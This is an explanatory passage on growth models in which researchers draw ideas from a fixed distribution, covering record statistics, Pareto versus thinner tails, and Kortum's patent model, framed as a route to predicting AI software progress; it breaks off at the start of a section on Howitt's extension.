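# Growth models that draw ideas from a Pareto distribution, and what they predict for AI software progress

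## Why economists model research as random draws

Growth theory studies why output per person rises over decades and centuries. One family of growth models treats research as sampling. Each new technique is a random draw from a wide range of possible techniques, most of them no better than what people already have, and the economy uses the best one found so far. Economists built these models to explain why productivity in rich countries grows no faster than it did in the middle of the twentieth century, even though those countries now employ many times more researchers. The same reasoning applies to narrower technologies such as AI software, where researchers also try many things and keep what works.

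### Productivity and ideas

GDP per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, a steadiness that the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, takes as the fact to explain. Part of the growth has plain causes, such as more schooling. Economists subtract the contribution of the inputs they can measure and give the name total factor productivity, or TFP, to whatever remains. In the standard equation,

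output = A × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

A is TFP and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If α is one third, and capital grows by 3 percent a year, labour by 1 percent and output by 3 percent, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth in output and labour for two thirds of a point. The other 1.3 points or so are growth in TFP.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) divides the 2 points of yearly growth since the 1950s into 1.3 from total factor productivity (TFP), 0.5 from education and 0.2 from a rise in the share of people with jobs. Not all of the 1.3 comes from ideas, because TFP is a remainder that includes anything that raises output without adding inputs. Jones illustrates this with an economy that makes steel and lattes from labour alone, and whose GDP is the square root of steel times lattes. TFP is 0.5 when half the workers are in each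 industry and 0.3 when 90 percent are in steel, even though the technology is the same. Jones attributes 0.3 of the 1.3 points to better allocation. One example is the allocation of talent, as white men held 94 percent of jobs as doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. He attributes the remaining point to ideas.

Ideas can sustain growth for so long because they are nonrival, meaning one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A firm needs a million computers to equip a million workers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. So income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person.

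*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) shows how reusing a design affects production. In its example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, or two million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has "trillion", but the multiplication gives millions.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output using the same design. If the firm also doubles the engineering time and gets a 30-megabyte design, it has doubled all its inputs and tripled its original output. Economists call this increasing returns, and it is why more research in one place can raise incomes everywhere.

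### Two equations for growth

Romer turned the point into a model of growth. Write A for the level of technology and R for research effort, the number of people doing research at a given moment. In the simplified form that Jones (1998), in *Growth*, gives it, Romer's equation is

growth rate of A = δ × R

where δ (delta) is a constant. A fixed number of researchers produces a fixed percentage improvement every year, for ever. Double the number and the growth rate doubles, also for ever.

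That is a strong prediction, and it fails. A growing population brings a growing number of researchers, so the growth rate itself should have risen exponentially through the twentieth century. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified equation:

growth rate of A = δ × R / A^(1 − φ), with φ below 1

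The new exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect present research, an effect called the knowledge spillover. Earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones if φ is positive, and make new ones harder to find if φ is negative, because the easy ones have already been found. Romer's equation is the special case φ = 1. For any lower value, the denominator grows as technology advances, so a given percentage improvement takes more research than it used to.

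The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. For the growth of A to hold steady, the top and the bottom of the fraction must rise at the same pace. If research effort grows at rate n, and A grows at rate g, the bottom grows at (1 − φ) times g, and so

g = n / (1 − φ)

When research effort grows by 3 percent a year, technology grows by 3 percent a year if φ is 0 and by 1 percent if φ is −2. If research effort stops growing, technology still improves, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research causes the growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows, which ultimately depends on population growth. In Romer's model, permanently raising the share of people in research permanently raises economic growth. In Jones's model, it raises growth only temporarily, but leaves income higher than it would otherwise have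 been.

Several economists tried to preserve the more hopeful conclusion. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto and others assumed that a larger population also makes a larger variety of products, so that the number of researchers per product, and with it the growth rate, stays the same. Jones replied that this requires two coincidences, with the number of products rising exactly in proportion to population and φ equal to exactly 1 within each product line. Otherwise, growth either explodes or again depends on the size of the economy or on population growth. He conceded at the time that the right values could be found only by measurement.

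The quantity to measure is research productivity, the growth rate of productivity divided by research effort. In Romer's equation it is constant at δ, while in Jones's it equals δ / A^(1 − φ) and falls as technology advances. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) starts from the observation that research employment in the United States had grown sixfold in four decades while productivity growth had stayed roughly constant, which implies that research productivity fell to about a sixth of its former level.

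Jones's equation allows for such a fall, but economists choose φ to fit the historical record. The equation therefore doesn't explain why one discovery should make the next one harder, or by how much.

### Research as search

*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) gives one answer, based on sugarcane breeding at a research station in Barbados. Once breeders knew how to make the cane flower, they could cross plants at random, grow the seedlings and keep any that beat the varieties already in the fields. The station did this from 1880 to 1939. It released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, one between 1914 and 1928, and one important variety and three minor ones after that. In 1929 it also began crossing plants chosen for particular traits, which produced 14 commercially important varieties by 1939. The first five took 1,800 seedlings each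 and the next nine took 2,700 each, while the older programme used 13,000 seedlings per success over the same decade.

Finding a better plant in one population gets harder as the best plant so far improves, and a new population makes it easier again. This pattern is easy to recognize, but a few dozen releases from one station are weak evidence for a general law.

Evenson and Kislev modeled this mathematically by borrowing from George Stigler's work on how people search for information in markets. In their model, a research team runs a number of trials in each period. Each trial, which later papers call an idea draw, produces one new technique. Its productivity is a random sample from a probability distribution, a rule that gives the chance of every possible outcome. If the best result of the period beats the technique in use, farmers switch to it. Otherwise, they keep the old one and the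 team tries again. The productivity of the best technique found so far is the frontier (Z), a draw that beats the frontier is a record, and the total number of draws made so far is the research stock (K).

Progress in this model slows down because each new technique has to beat the best one found so far. Evenson and Kislev worked with the exponential distribution, in which the chance of a draw above a given level shrinks by a constant factor with each equal step up. If yields are measured in units of the average draw, one more trial raises the yield by an average of 0.14 when the technique in use stands at 2, counting trials that bring no improvement. When the technique in use stands at 5, the average gain is 0.007, a twentieth as much. The cost of a trial stays the same, so it eventually exceeds the expected return, and a sensible team stops.

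At that point Evenson and Kislev call the field exhausted, but only in an economic sense. Better techniques remain, and a fall in the cost of a trial would restart the search. Otherwise, restarting it takes basic research, which changes the distribution itself. Basic research can raise the average draw, as the chosen crosses did in Barbados. It can widen the spread, as the International Rice Research Institute did when it collected 15,000 varieties of rice. It can also open a distribution that nobody has searched.

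If basic research raises the average trial result at a steady pace and the team keeps running the same number of trials, technology in the field eventually improves at the same pace as basic research. Running more trials narrows the gap between what science allows and what farmers do, but doesn't speed up progress in the long run. This is disappointing for a theory of growth, because basic research, which drives the growth, comes from outside the model.

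### The Pareto distribution

Whether search alone can sustain growth depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which covers the rare, very good draws. Once the frontier is high, a draw from the middle of the distribution cannot exceed it.

In a Pareto distribution the chance that a draw exceeds x is

x^(−β), for x of 1 or more

and β (beta) is the tail exponent. Take β = 2. One draw in 100 exceeds 10, and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. With β = 1 the tail is much fatter, and one draw in 100 exceeds 100. A higher exponent makes large draws rarer.

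With β = 2, one draw in 100 exceeds 10, and one in 100 of those exceeds 100, so a tenfold improvement is as likely from 10 as it was from 1. Incomes and city sizes roughly follow Pareto distributions. In an exponential distribution with an average of 1, by contrast, about one draw in 22,000 exceeds 10, and fewer than one in 10^43 exceeds 100. Distributions whose tails fall away faster than any Pareto tail are called thin-tailed, and they include the exponential and the normal distribution, or bell curve.

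Research is hard even when ideas come from a fat-tailed distribution. If the frontier stands at 10 and β is 2, then 99 draws in 100 fall short of the technique in use, and the lecture note *Innovation as a search process* calls these false starts. But a draw that does beat the frontier improves on it by the same percentage, on average, as a record did when the frontier stood at 2.

Bental and Peled (1991), in *Searching for Investment Opportunities*, put Pareto draws into a model of a whole economy. Each draw uses up a fixed amount of a firm's capital. After every draw, the firm either puts its remaining capital into production with the technique it has just found or draws again. Firms with more capital are choosier, and the lowest productivity a firm will accept rises roughly as its capital to the power 1/β. Output also rises directly with capital, to the power α, capital's share of income.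 Together, these two effects make expected output rise at least as fast as capital to the power α + 1/β.

If that sum exceeds 1, doubling the capital more than doubles the expected output. Part of the extra output is saved and pays for more draws, so expected growth can go on indefinitely even though the distribution never changes, with no outside push from basic research. This places a demanding condition on the tail. With β = 2, as Bental and Peled point out, capital's share has to exceed one half. With a share of one third, a common textbook value, β has to be below 1.5.

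In the published version, *The Accumulation of Wealth and the Cyclical Generation of New Technologies* (Bental and Peled, 1996), growth comes in cycles. A big discovery ends a phase of search, and firms exploit it for a while before searching becomes profitable again. In *Quantitative Growth Effects of Subsidies in a Search Theoretic R&D Model* (2002), Bental and Peled fitted the model to Israeli business between 1975 and 1990. In the model, the best technique of each period becomes public at its end, so every firm can use it in the next. Firms may search too little because they ignore this benefit to others when deciding how long to search. In the fitted model, a transfer to business of about 2 percent of output raised annual growth by about half a percentage point, whether or not the government reserved the money for research. About a third of the gain came from better techniques and the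 rest from faster capital growth.

Samuel Kortum credited both lines of work in an early version of his own model, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994). It starts from Evenson and Kislev's search model, takes the Pareto assumption from Bental and Peled, and lets a growing number of researchers supply the draws. That version became the standard one, and it raises the question of when sampling from an unchanging distribution gives steady exponential growth in any technology, and whether the tail has to be Pareto.

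The other question is how fast the sampling models predict AI software will progress, both before and after AI starts contributing to the research. Software progress is growth in what AI achieves with a fixed amount of computing power, through better algorithms, training methods and data. It relates to computing power roughly as TFP relates to capital and labour. A better training method is nonrival, like Romer's disk-drive design, and a team looking for one runs many experiments and keeps the few that beat current practice. But research effort on AI software could grow without population growth. Jones (2021) raises the prospect that AI could augment or even replace human researchers, and an AI system that makes better AI software would add to the research effort that produced it.

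## How the best idea improves as more ideas are tried

How fast the frontier rises depends on how often a new draw beats it and by how much. The shape of the distribution affects the size of the improvements but not their frequency, which depends only on the number of draws so far.

### How often a draw sets a record

Suppose researchers have drawn K ideas independently from one distribution, and no two have exactly the same productivity. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one is a record with probability 1/K. The next draw will set a record with probability 1/(K + 1), which is close to 1/K when K is large. This result doesn't depend on the distribution, so it holds for Pareto, exponential and normal draws.

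The expected number of records in K draws is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which grows very slowly. It is 5.19 for 100 draws, 7.49 for 1,000 and 14.39 for a million (Glick, *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, 1978).

Glick checked the rule against 65 years of monthly rain and snow in Vancouver. He counted the record highs and lows for each calendar month, reading the years both forwards and backwards, which gave 48 sequences with an average of 4.77 records each. The rule predicts 4.76. The match to the second decimal is luck, because the count for a single sequence has a standard deviation of 1.77. Doing the same with hours of sunshine gave an average of about 4.67.

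Records also become rarer as the search goes on. After K draws, the next K have an even chance of containing no record, because the best of all 2K draws is equally likely to be in either half. The typical wait for the next record is therefore as long as the search so far. In Glick's figures, the median wait is 4 draws between the second record and the third, 183 between the sixth and the seventh, and 1,316 between the eighth and the ninth.

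Kortum applied the same argument to patents in 1994. He counts an idea as patentable if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. When the research stock is K, on average a fraction 1/K of new ideas qualify, whatever distribution they are drawn from. If researchers try R ideas in a year, they can expect about R/K patentable ones, and R/K is also the growth rate of K. When K grows by 4 percent a year, a product averages 0.04 patentable ideas a year, or one every 25 years.

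### The chance that the next draw is better

The figure 1/K is an average over all possible outcomes of the first K draws. If an early draw was extraordinarily good, the next draw's chance of beating it is much lower than 1/K.

Write P(x) for the chance that a draw exceeds x, and Z for the frontier. P(Z) is then the chance that the next draw beats the frontier. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones proves that as K grows, the distribution of

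K × P(Z)

approaches an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. In other words, the chance that K × P(Z) is at least m approaches e^(−m), for any m of zero or more.

The proof takes three steps. The frontier is no higher than x only if all K draws are no higher than x, so

chance that Z ≤ x = (1 − P(x))^K

Now choose x to be the level at which P(x) = m/K. Because P falls as x rises, K × P(Z) is at least m exactly when Z is no higher than this x. The chance of that is

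(1 − m/K)^K

and this expression tends to e^(−m) as K grows. The approximation is good quite early. With K = 100 and m = 1 the exact value is 0.366, and the limit is 0.368.

About 1/K of a distribution lies above the best of K draws, whatever the distribution's shape, as long as it is continuous. Jones explains why in his lecture slides by looking at ranks instead of productivities. Each draw x has a number P(x), the share of the distribution that lies above it. A draw has a 5 percent chance of landing in the top 5 percent, and the same holds for any other percentage, so these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The frontier is the draw with the smallest number, and the smallest of K numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 is about 1/K.

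The theorem needs only a continuous distribution whose tail probability keeps falling as x rises, so it covers even distributions with a ceiling. If productivity is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, for example, the gap between the frontier and the ceiling shrinks roughly as 1/K. Classical extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, needs stronger assumptions about the tail because it describes the maximum itself. Jones notes that statisticians have published related results since at least 1959. He adds the link between the rise of the maximum and both the number of draws and the shape of the tail.

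Luck still matters a lot in any single search. After 100 draws, the median chance that the next draw beats the best so far is 0.7 percent. In one search out of 20, the chance is below 0.05 percent because one of the draws was already exceptionally good, and in another one out of 20 it is about 3 percent or more.

### How high the frontier gets

To find the frontier itself, write ε (epsilon) for the exponential random variable with mean 1, set P(Z) = ε/K, and solve for Z. For a Pareto distribution P(Z) is Z^(−β), which gives

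Z = K^(1/β) × ε^(−1/β)

The frontier is the product of a trend, K^(1/β), and a random factor, ε^(−1/β), which has a Fréchet distribution. The chance that the factor is no more than x is the chance that ε is at least x^(−β), which is e^(−x^(−β)). For large x, the chance of exceeding x is close to x^(−β), so the frontier has the same fat tail as the draws. With β = 2, the factor has a median of 1.2 and exceeds 4.4 one time in 20. Its distribution doesn't depend on K, so the frontier's proportional spread around the trend is the same after a million draws as after a hundred.

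For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, P(Z) is e^(−Z), and

Z = log K − log ε

where log is the natural logarithm. The frontier now rises with the logarithm of the number of draws, and luck adds to it or subtracts from it instead of multiplying it. The typical size of the random term doesn't change, so it matters less and less as log K rises.

The tail of a normal distribution falls faster still, roughly as e^(−x²/2) when the standard deviation is 1. Setting this equal to 1/K gives a frontier of about √(2 log K). This approximation becomes accurate only slowly as K grows. Between 100 draws and a million, it rises by a factor of 1.73, while the median of the actual frontier rises by a factor of 1.96.

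Jones also works out the case of the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of productivity follows a normal distribution. The frontier is then roughly e raised to the square root of 2 log K, which grows faster than any power of log K but more slowly than any power of K. The table shows the median frontier for all four distributions. The exponential has a mean of 1, and the normal is measured in standard deviations above its mean.

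| Distribution of draws | Frontier grows with | K = 100 | K = 10,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, β = 2 | K^(1/2) | 12 | 120 | 1,201 |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 log K) | 12 | 45 | 125 |
| Exponential | log K | 5.0 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Normal | √(2 log K) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Each hundredfold increase in draws multiplies the Pareto frontier by 10 and adds 4.6 to the exponential one. The lognormal's median frontier is almost the same as the Pareto's after 100 draws but about a tenth as high after a million, so data from a field with a short history of draws could fit either distribution.

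### When the number of draws grows at a steady rate

Suppose K grows at a constant rate g, so that log K rises by g every year. The trend in the Pareto frontier is K^(1/β), and its logarithm rises by g/β every year. The frontier therefore grows, on average, at the rate

g / β

If the number of ideas tried grows at g = 4 percent a year and the Pareto tail exponent β is 2, the best idea improves by 2 percent a year, however many ideas have already been tried.

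With exponential draws, the frontier rises each year by g times the average draw, or 0.04 average draws at g = 4 percent. Its growth rate is therefore 0.8 percent when the frontier is at 5.0 and 0.28 percent when it is at 14.2. The frontier keeps rising forever, but its growth rate tends to zero. Lognormal draws give a milder slowdown, from 1.4 percent a year at K = 100 to 0.8 percent at K = 1,000,000. Under any of these thinner tails, steady exponential growth would need a research stock that grows faster than exponentially, as it does in models where researchers combine ideas.

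If the number of draws grows 4 percent a year, going from 100 draws to a million takes 230 years. By Glick's figures, the expected number of new records in that time is 14.39 − 5.19, or 9.2, for every distribution. With a Pareto distribution and β = 2, each record raises the logarithm of the frontier by 0.5 on average, so 9.2 records raise it by 4.6, which means the frontier grows a hundredfold. With an exponential distribution, each record raises the frontier itself by 1 on average, so 9.2 records take it from 5.0 to 14.2. The difference in growth comes entirely from the size of each record relative to the existing frontier.

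K counts every draw ever made, so its growth rate is this year's draws divided by all past draws. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, K's growth rate eventually settles at 4 percent too, whatever it was at first. If research effort stays constant, K grows by a constant amount each year, and its growth rate falls towards zero. With β = 2, a team that makes 100 draws every year doubles its frontier between the end of year 1 and the end of year 4, again by the end of year 16, and again by the end of year 64.

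### What the arithmetic assumes

Real draws are rarely independent. Recipes that share most of their ingredients tend to perform alike, and researchers often try variations on something that has already worked. Jones leaves correlated draws for later research but expects the theorem to hold if the correlation fades quickly, because a block of related draws then behaves like a single independent draw. If every ten draws amount to one, K/10 replaces K. With β = 2, this makes the frontier about 3.2 times lower at every date but leaves its growth rate unchanged. Correlation has a larger effect if whole lines of research succeed or fail together. The effective number of draws is then closer to the number of lines, and growth depends on how fast researchers open new ones.

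The formulas also assume that the distribution never changes. Glick cites a comparison by F. G. Foster and A. Stuart, who found that record annual rainfalls at Oxford were much rarer than record performances in British athletics championships. Recruitment and training of athletes improved over the decades, so later performances came from a better distribution. Fewer than 5 percent of random sequences of 100 observations contain ten or more record highs, so that many records suggest that the distribution is changing.

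The distribution of ideas could itself improve over time, as it can in athletics. In Evenson and Kislev's account, basic research raises the average draw, and Kortum (1997) allows past research to improve the distributions that researchers sample from. Jones keeps the distribution fixed and defends this by treating it as the set of all technologies that could ever exist. The smartphone could not be invented before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, but in his model such dependencies affect only the order of discovery, because new ideas become ingredients for later ones.

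Suppose K grows by 4 percent a year, the Pareto exponent β is 2, and the distribution improves so that each new draw's productivity, apart from its random part, is 1 percent higher each year. The frontier then grows by 3 percent a year, with 2 points from the search and 1 from the improvement in the distribution. A fixed distribution with β = 4/3 would give the same 3 percent. Data on research effort and productivity growth can't distinguish the two cases, so an estimate of β from such data may partly reflect improvement in the distribution.

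The model assumes that the economy uses only the best draw, which makes sense when techniques are alternatives. A farmer plants one variety of sugarcane in a field, and a better variety replaces it. But the farmer can also use a better fertilizer on the same cane, and the two gains add up. The model then needs separate searches for varieties and fertilizers, each with its own draws and its own frontier. Jones and Kortum do something similar by giving every product its own series of draws. Averaging over many products also evens out the luck in each search, so total productivity follows the trend even though any single product improves in jumps.

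## Kortum's model: how Pareto draws give steady growth

American industry employed 229,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1957 and 720,000 in 1989, an increase of 3.6 percent a year. Over the same period, total factor productivity in private business grew by about 1.3 percent a year, and the number of inventions that Americans patented at home showed little trend. Kortum designed his 1994 model to explain these three facts together by applying the arithmetic of records to every product in an economy.

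### The patent puzzle

The flat patent record is the least secure of the three facts. Kortum counted only inventions whose owners first sought protection in the United States, because most foreign patents come from research done elsewhere. With foreign patents included, the series would have risen clearly. His series still rose from 39,200 successful applications in 1957 to 58,500 in 1989, though he judged the trend small relative to the fluctuations. He also relied on Zvi Griliches's finding of little trend in domestic applications since the 1920s, and on his own work with Jonathan Eaton, which found no trend between 1952 and 1990 in France, Germany, Britain or the United States. Japan was the exception in their sample. American patenting has risen since, and Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) cites a study in which patents per unit of research had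 also risen.

Over the period Kortum studied, patents per hundred industrial researchers fell from 17 to 8. Most growth models of the time assumed that inventions rise in proportion to research, so they predicted three times as many. Treating the stock of past patents as a measure of knowledge didn't fit the data either. If inventors add the same number of patents every year, the stock grows by a smaller percentage each year, so productivity growth should have slowed too.

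Patents per researcher could fall because patentable inventions become harder to find, because they become valuable enough to justify more effort, or because inventors patent a smaller share of what they invent. Kortum's model relies on the first two. He concluded in an earlier paper that the third must also contribute, but surveys of research managers showed no sign of it, and he left the question open.

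### From ideas to patents

The model economy makes a fixed number of products, J, and everyone works in either production or research. Each researcher has ideas at random moments, one per unit of time on average. Each idea is a way of making one randomly chosen product, at a quality drawn from a distribution that never changes. An idea is patented if its quality is higher than that of every earlier idea for the same product.

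Let K be the research stock of the whole economy. Each product has then had K/J ideas on average, so the next idea sets a record with probability of about J/K. With R researchers producing R ideas a year,

patents per year = J × R / K

If research effort grows at rate n, the research stock eventually grows at n too, and the number of patents per year settles at J × n. With 1.4 million products and 3.6 percent growth, that would be about 50,000 patents a year. The number of researchers can triple without changing this, because the chance that any one idea is good enough to patent falls to a third.

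The patent equation holds for any continuous distribution of quality, so the shape of the tail can't be inferred from a flat patent record. Patenting stays flat only if research has been growing steadily for a long time. If the research stock were growing by only 1 percent a year when research effort began to grow by 3.6 percent, the stock would still be growing by only 2.5 percent fifty years later, and patenting would have more than doubled. Kortum assumes that this adjustment is already complete. In a separate paper, he tested the equation directly and found that patenting rises with current research and falls with a proxy for the stock of past research, as the equation predicts.

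### From patents to growth

Kortum measures productivity by the geometric mean, across products, of the best quality available. A geometric mean suits this because improvements multiply. If one patent raises a product's quality by a factor of 1.2 and the next raises it by a factor of 1.5, the product becomes 1.8 times as good, and the logarithms of the two factors add up. The growth rate of productivity is therefore the number of patents per product per year times the average logarithm of the improvement factor.

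Kortum calls the factor by which a patent improves on the previous best its inventive step. When draws come from a Pareto distribution with tail exponent β, the chance that a step exceeds y is y^(−β), and the average logarithm of the step is 1/β. Multiplying this by the patent rate gives the same growth rate as for a single search,

growth rate of productivity = (1/β) × R/K

With research growing by 3.6 percent a year and β = 2.8, each product gets 0.036 patents a year and each patent adds 0.36 to the logarithm of quality. Productivity therefore grows by 1.3 percent a year.

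Each patent raises productivity by a percentage, so a constant flow of patents makes it grow exponentially. This resolves the difficulty with measuring knowledge by the patent stock. Productivity depends on the number of ideas people have tried, and the patent count rises only with the logarithm of that number.

Steps vary widely in size. With β = 2.8, half of all patents improve their product by less than 28 percent, and one in ten improves it by 130 percent or more. With β = 10, the median step is 7 percent, and one in ten is 26 percent or more.

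### Why the distribution has to be Pareto

For steady patenting to produce steady growth, the typical inventive step must stay the same size as the frontier rises. Kortum proved that only Pareto distributions meet this requirement.

Write P(x) for the chance that a draw exceeds x, and measure quality so that the lowest possible draw is 1. Suppose the best quality so far is z and a new idea beats it. The chance that it does so by a factor of more than y is

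P(z × y) / P(z)

For a product at the lowest quality, where z is 1, this is simply P(y). If the size of steps is to be the same at every frontier, the two must be equal, so

P(z × y) = P(z) × P(y)

for every z and y of at least 1. Knowing P at a single point then determines it everywhere. Suppose one draw in four exceeds 2. By the equation, one in 16 exceeds 4 and one in 64 exceeds 8. P(√2) must be one half, since its square is P(2). The same reasoning covers every fractional power of 2, and the gaps between them close because P can never rise as x increases. Every number above 1 is some power of 2, and the chance of exceeding 2^k is (1/4)^k, which equals (2^k)^(−2). So P(x) is x^(−2), a Pareto distribution with β = 2. If one draw in eight exceeded 2, the same steps would give β = 3.

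With draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, proportional improvements shrink as the frontier rises. When the frontier is at 5, 61 percent of new records beat it by more than 10 percent, but when it is at 50, fewer than 1 percent do. With Pareto draws and β = 2, the figure is 83 percent at both levels.

Kortum's condition looks stricter than necessary, since it keeps the whole distribution of steps constant while growth depends only on the average logarithm. But the weaker condition leads to the same place. Let Q(u) be the chance that the logarithm of a draw exceeds u. When the logarithm of the frontier is u, records exceed it on average by the area under Q beyond u, divided by Q(u). If this average is a constant c, then

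area under Q beyond u = c × Q(u)

Differentiating both sides gives −Q(u) = c × Q′(u), so Q falls at the constant proportional rate 1/c. Therefore Q(u) = e^(−u/c) and P(x) = x^(−1/c), which is a Pareto distribution with β = 1/c.

Jones notes that the result requires only the upper tail of the distribution to be Pareto. The proof also assumes a constant flow of patents. If the number of draws grew faster than exponentially, patents would become more frequent, and steps could shrink without slowing growth.

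### Why people keep doing research

Research effort can grow steadily only if people are willing to do research even though their chance of success keeps falling. In Kortum's model they are willing, because the reward for success grows as fast as the difficulty of achieving it.

The owner of the best technique for a product competes with the owner of the second best. The rival can't sell below its own cost, so the leader can set a price above its own cost by the full inventive step and still keep every customer. If the step is 25 percent, the leader can charge 25 percent above its cost, and profit is 20 percent of sales. Consumers spread their spending evenly across products, so sales of each product grow with the size of the economy.

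A researcher finds a patentable idea with probability J/K per unit of time. If people can choose between research and production, the expected reward from research must equal the production wage, so a new patent must be worth K/J in wages. When K grows by 3.6 percent a year, after 19 years researchers need twice as long to find a patentable idea, and a patent must be worth twice as much in wages.

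The value of a new patent grows at the same rate as total spending. As research increases, any existing patent is more likely to be displaced by a better idea each year. But newer patents are also harder to beat because the productivity frontier is higher. These two effects cancel, so the expected life of a new patent stays the same. A constant share of the population therefore does research, and productivity grows at the rate of population growth divided by β. If the population stopped growing, research in Kortum's model would eventually stop, and so would productivity growth.

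The same calculation predicts how quickly patents lose their value. In the model, a patent survives as long as it remains the best idea for its product. Each year 3.6 percent of the surviving patents fall behind, so half are still in the lead after 19 years. Patents lapsed faster in practice. In Germany, where owners must pay an annual fee to keep a patent, they let more than 10 percent lapse each year once the patents were five years old, and rates in France and Britain were similarly high. Kortum thought imitation, which his model leaves out, probably explains the difference.

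### Fitting the model to the United States

In Kortum's 1994 paper, the Pareto tail is x^(−1/λ), so λ is 1/β. With research growing at 3.6 percent a year, β must be 1.8 to match the 2 percent growth of total factor productivity in manufacturing, and 2.8 to match the 1.3 percent in private business. The 3.6 percent is a lower bound because it excludes any rise in the average researcher's skills, and faster growth in research would imply a higher β.

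Economists had often regressed productivity growth on growth in the stock of past research. In the model, the coefficient in such a regression is 1/β, so these studies also estimated β indirectly. Their coefficients were generally below 0.1, which implies a β above 10.

A second piece of evidence is how much research people choose to do. Industrial research spending was 3.0 percent of total employee compensation in 1957 and 3.3 percent in 1989. Kortum calculated the share his model predicts for different values of β and of the annual discount rate, the rate at which people mark down future benefits.

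| Kortum's λ | β | Annual growth from research | Research share, 7% discount rate | Research share, 11% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 2.8 | 1.3% | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.36% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.18% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

If research produces all of the growth in private business, the model predicts at least four times as much research as people actually do. It matches the actual research share of 3.3 percent when β is between about 10 and 20, but research then accounts for only 10 to 20 percent of the 2 percent annual growth in output per hour. Kortum attributed the rest to a steady, unexplained fall in production costs, which he added to the model.

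Kortum's other explanation is that real inventors lose profits to imitators, while inventors in the model lose them only when someone has a better idea. If inventors keep only part of what their ideas are worth, they will do less research than the model predicts, even with a β of 2.8. The lapse rates of European patents support this explanation, since patents lose their value about three times as fast as the model allows. We therefore can't tell from the observed research share whether the tail is thin or the rewards are poor.

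Data on individual firms can't be used to estimate β either. Among the patents still in the lead at a given date, the distribution of quality is the same whatever year they come from, because an old patent survives only if it was unusually good. A firm that does a lot of research ends up leading in more products, but the average quality of its products is no higher than other firms'. In the model, regressing firms' productivity growth on their research would give a coefficient of zero, however much research contributes to the economy. Estimates have to come from whole economies, or perhaps whole industries.

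In the 1994 model, the equilibrium has slightly too much research. At β = 2.8 and a discount rate of 11 percent, 14.1 percent of people choose research, while a planner maximizing everyone's welfare would choose 12 percent. Low wages in production cause the excess, rather than competition among researchers for the same patent. Because firms charge more than cost, wages buy only about 62 percent of what production workers make at this β, which pushes too many people into research. Kortum had checked this result for many parameter values without proving it in general, and expected it to reverse if researchers benefited from each other's work.

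The published version of the model puts research in a better light. Kortum (1997) calibrates four parameters and finds a social return to research of more than 20 percent a year, counting the benefits to everyone. The simpler 1994 model shows what such a figure involves. One extra year of research raises the research stock permanently, and the gain in output, set against the output lost by taking a worker out of production, amounts to an annual return of

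growth from research / share of people in research

With 3.3 percent of human resources in research, the return is 39 percent if β is 2.8, 11 percent if β is 10, and 5 percent if β is 20. By this formula, a return above 20 percent requires β below about 5.5 and at least 0.66 points of annual growth from research. Even a modest contribution to growth can bring a high return because research uses so few people.

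### How strong spillovers can be

In the 1994 model, past discoveries affect later researchers only by raising the standard they have to beat. Kortum left out knowledge spillovers to keep the model simple, but suggested that research successes could create general knowledge that shifts the distribution of undiscovered techniques. He expected that the hard part would be keeping the model consistent with the trends in patenting and productivity. Around the same time, Ricardo Caballero and Adam Jaffe estimated from patent citations that successive generations of patents had produced smaller and smaller spillovers.

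In the 1997 version, past research does improve the distributions, and Kortum found that the flat patent record limits how strong this effect can be. A simple case shows why. Take a single product on which researchers have tried K ideas, and suppose that past research multiplies the chance that a draw exceeds any given high level by K^γ, where γ (gamma) measures the strength of the spillover. An idea drawn at stock K is then worth K^γ draws from the original distribution. All the ideas so far are worth K^(1+γ)/(1+γ) original draws in total, so the chance that the next one sets a record is

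K^γ ÷ [K^(1+γ) / (1+γ)] = (1+γ) / K

Patents are 1 + γ times as frequent as they would be without spillovers, but their number still settles at a constant when research grows steadily. Productivity growth also rises by a factor of 1 + γ, to

(1 + γ) × (growth rate of K) / β

In the earlier example where the research stock grew by 4 percent a year, β was 2, and draws improved by 1 percent a year, γ is 0.5. Each product gets 0.06 patents a year instead of 0.04, and growth is 3 percent instead of 2.

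If each idea makes the next one 1 percent more likely to exceed any high level, the latest idea always counts for about 1 percent of all the effective draws so far, and the share of ideas that earn a patent stays at about 1 percent. A sixfold increase in researchers would then bring six times as many patents. The patent data that Kortum started from rule this out, but they are consistent with any fixed value of γ.

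Aggregate growth data therefore determine only the ratio β/(1 + γ). If research grows by 3.6 percent a year and produces growth of 1.3 percent, this ratio has to be about 2.8. That could mean β = 2.8 with no spillovers, or a much thinner tail of β = 5.5 with γ = 1. The number of patents per product would distinguish these cases, but nobody knows how many products there are in the model's sense.

### When draws keep up with the frontier

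In the lecture note *Innovation as a search process*, Peter Howitt extends the idea of spillovers. He argues that growth fades under constant research effort because researchers keep searching the same distribution after the state of the art has advanced.

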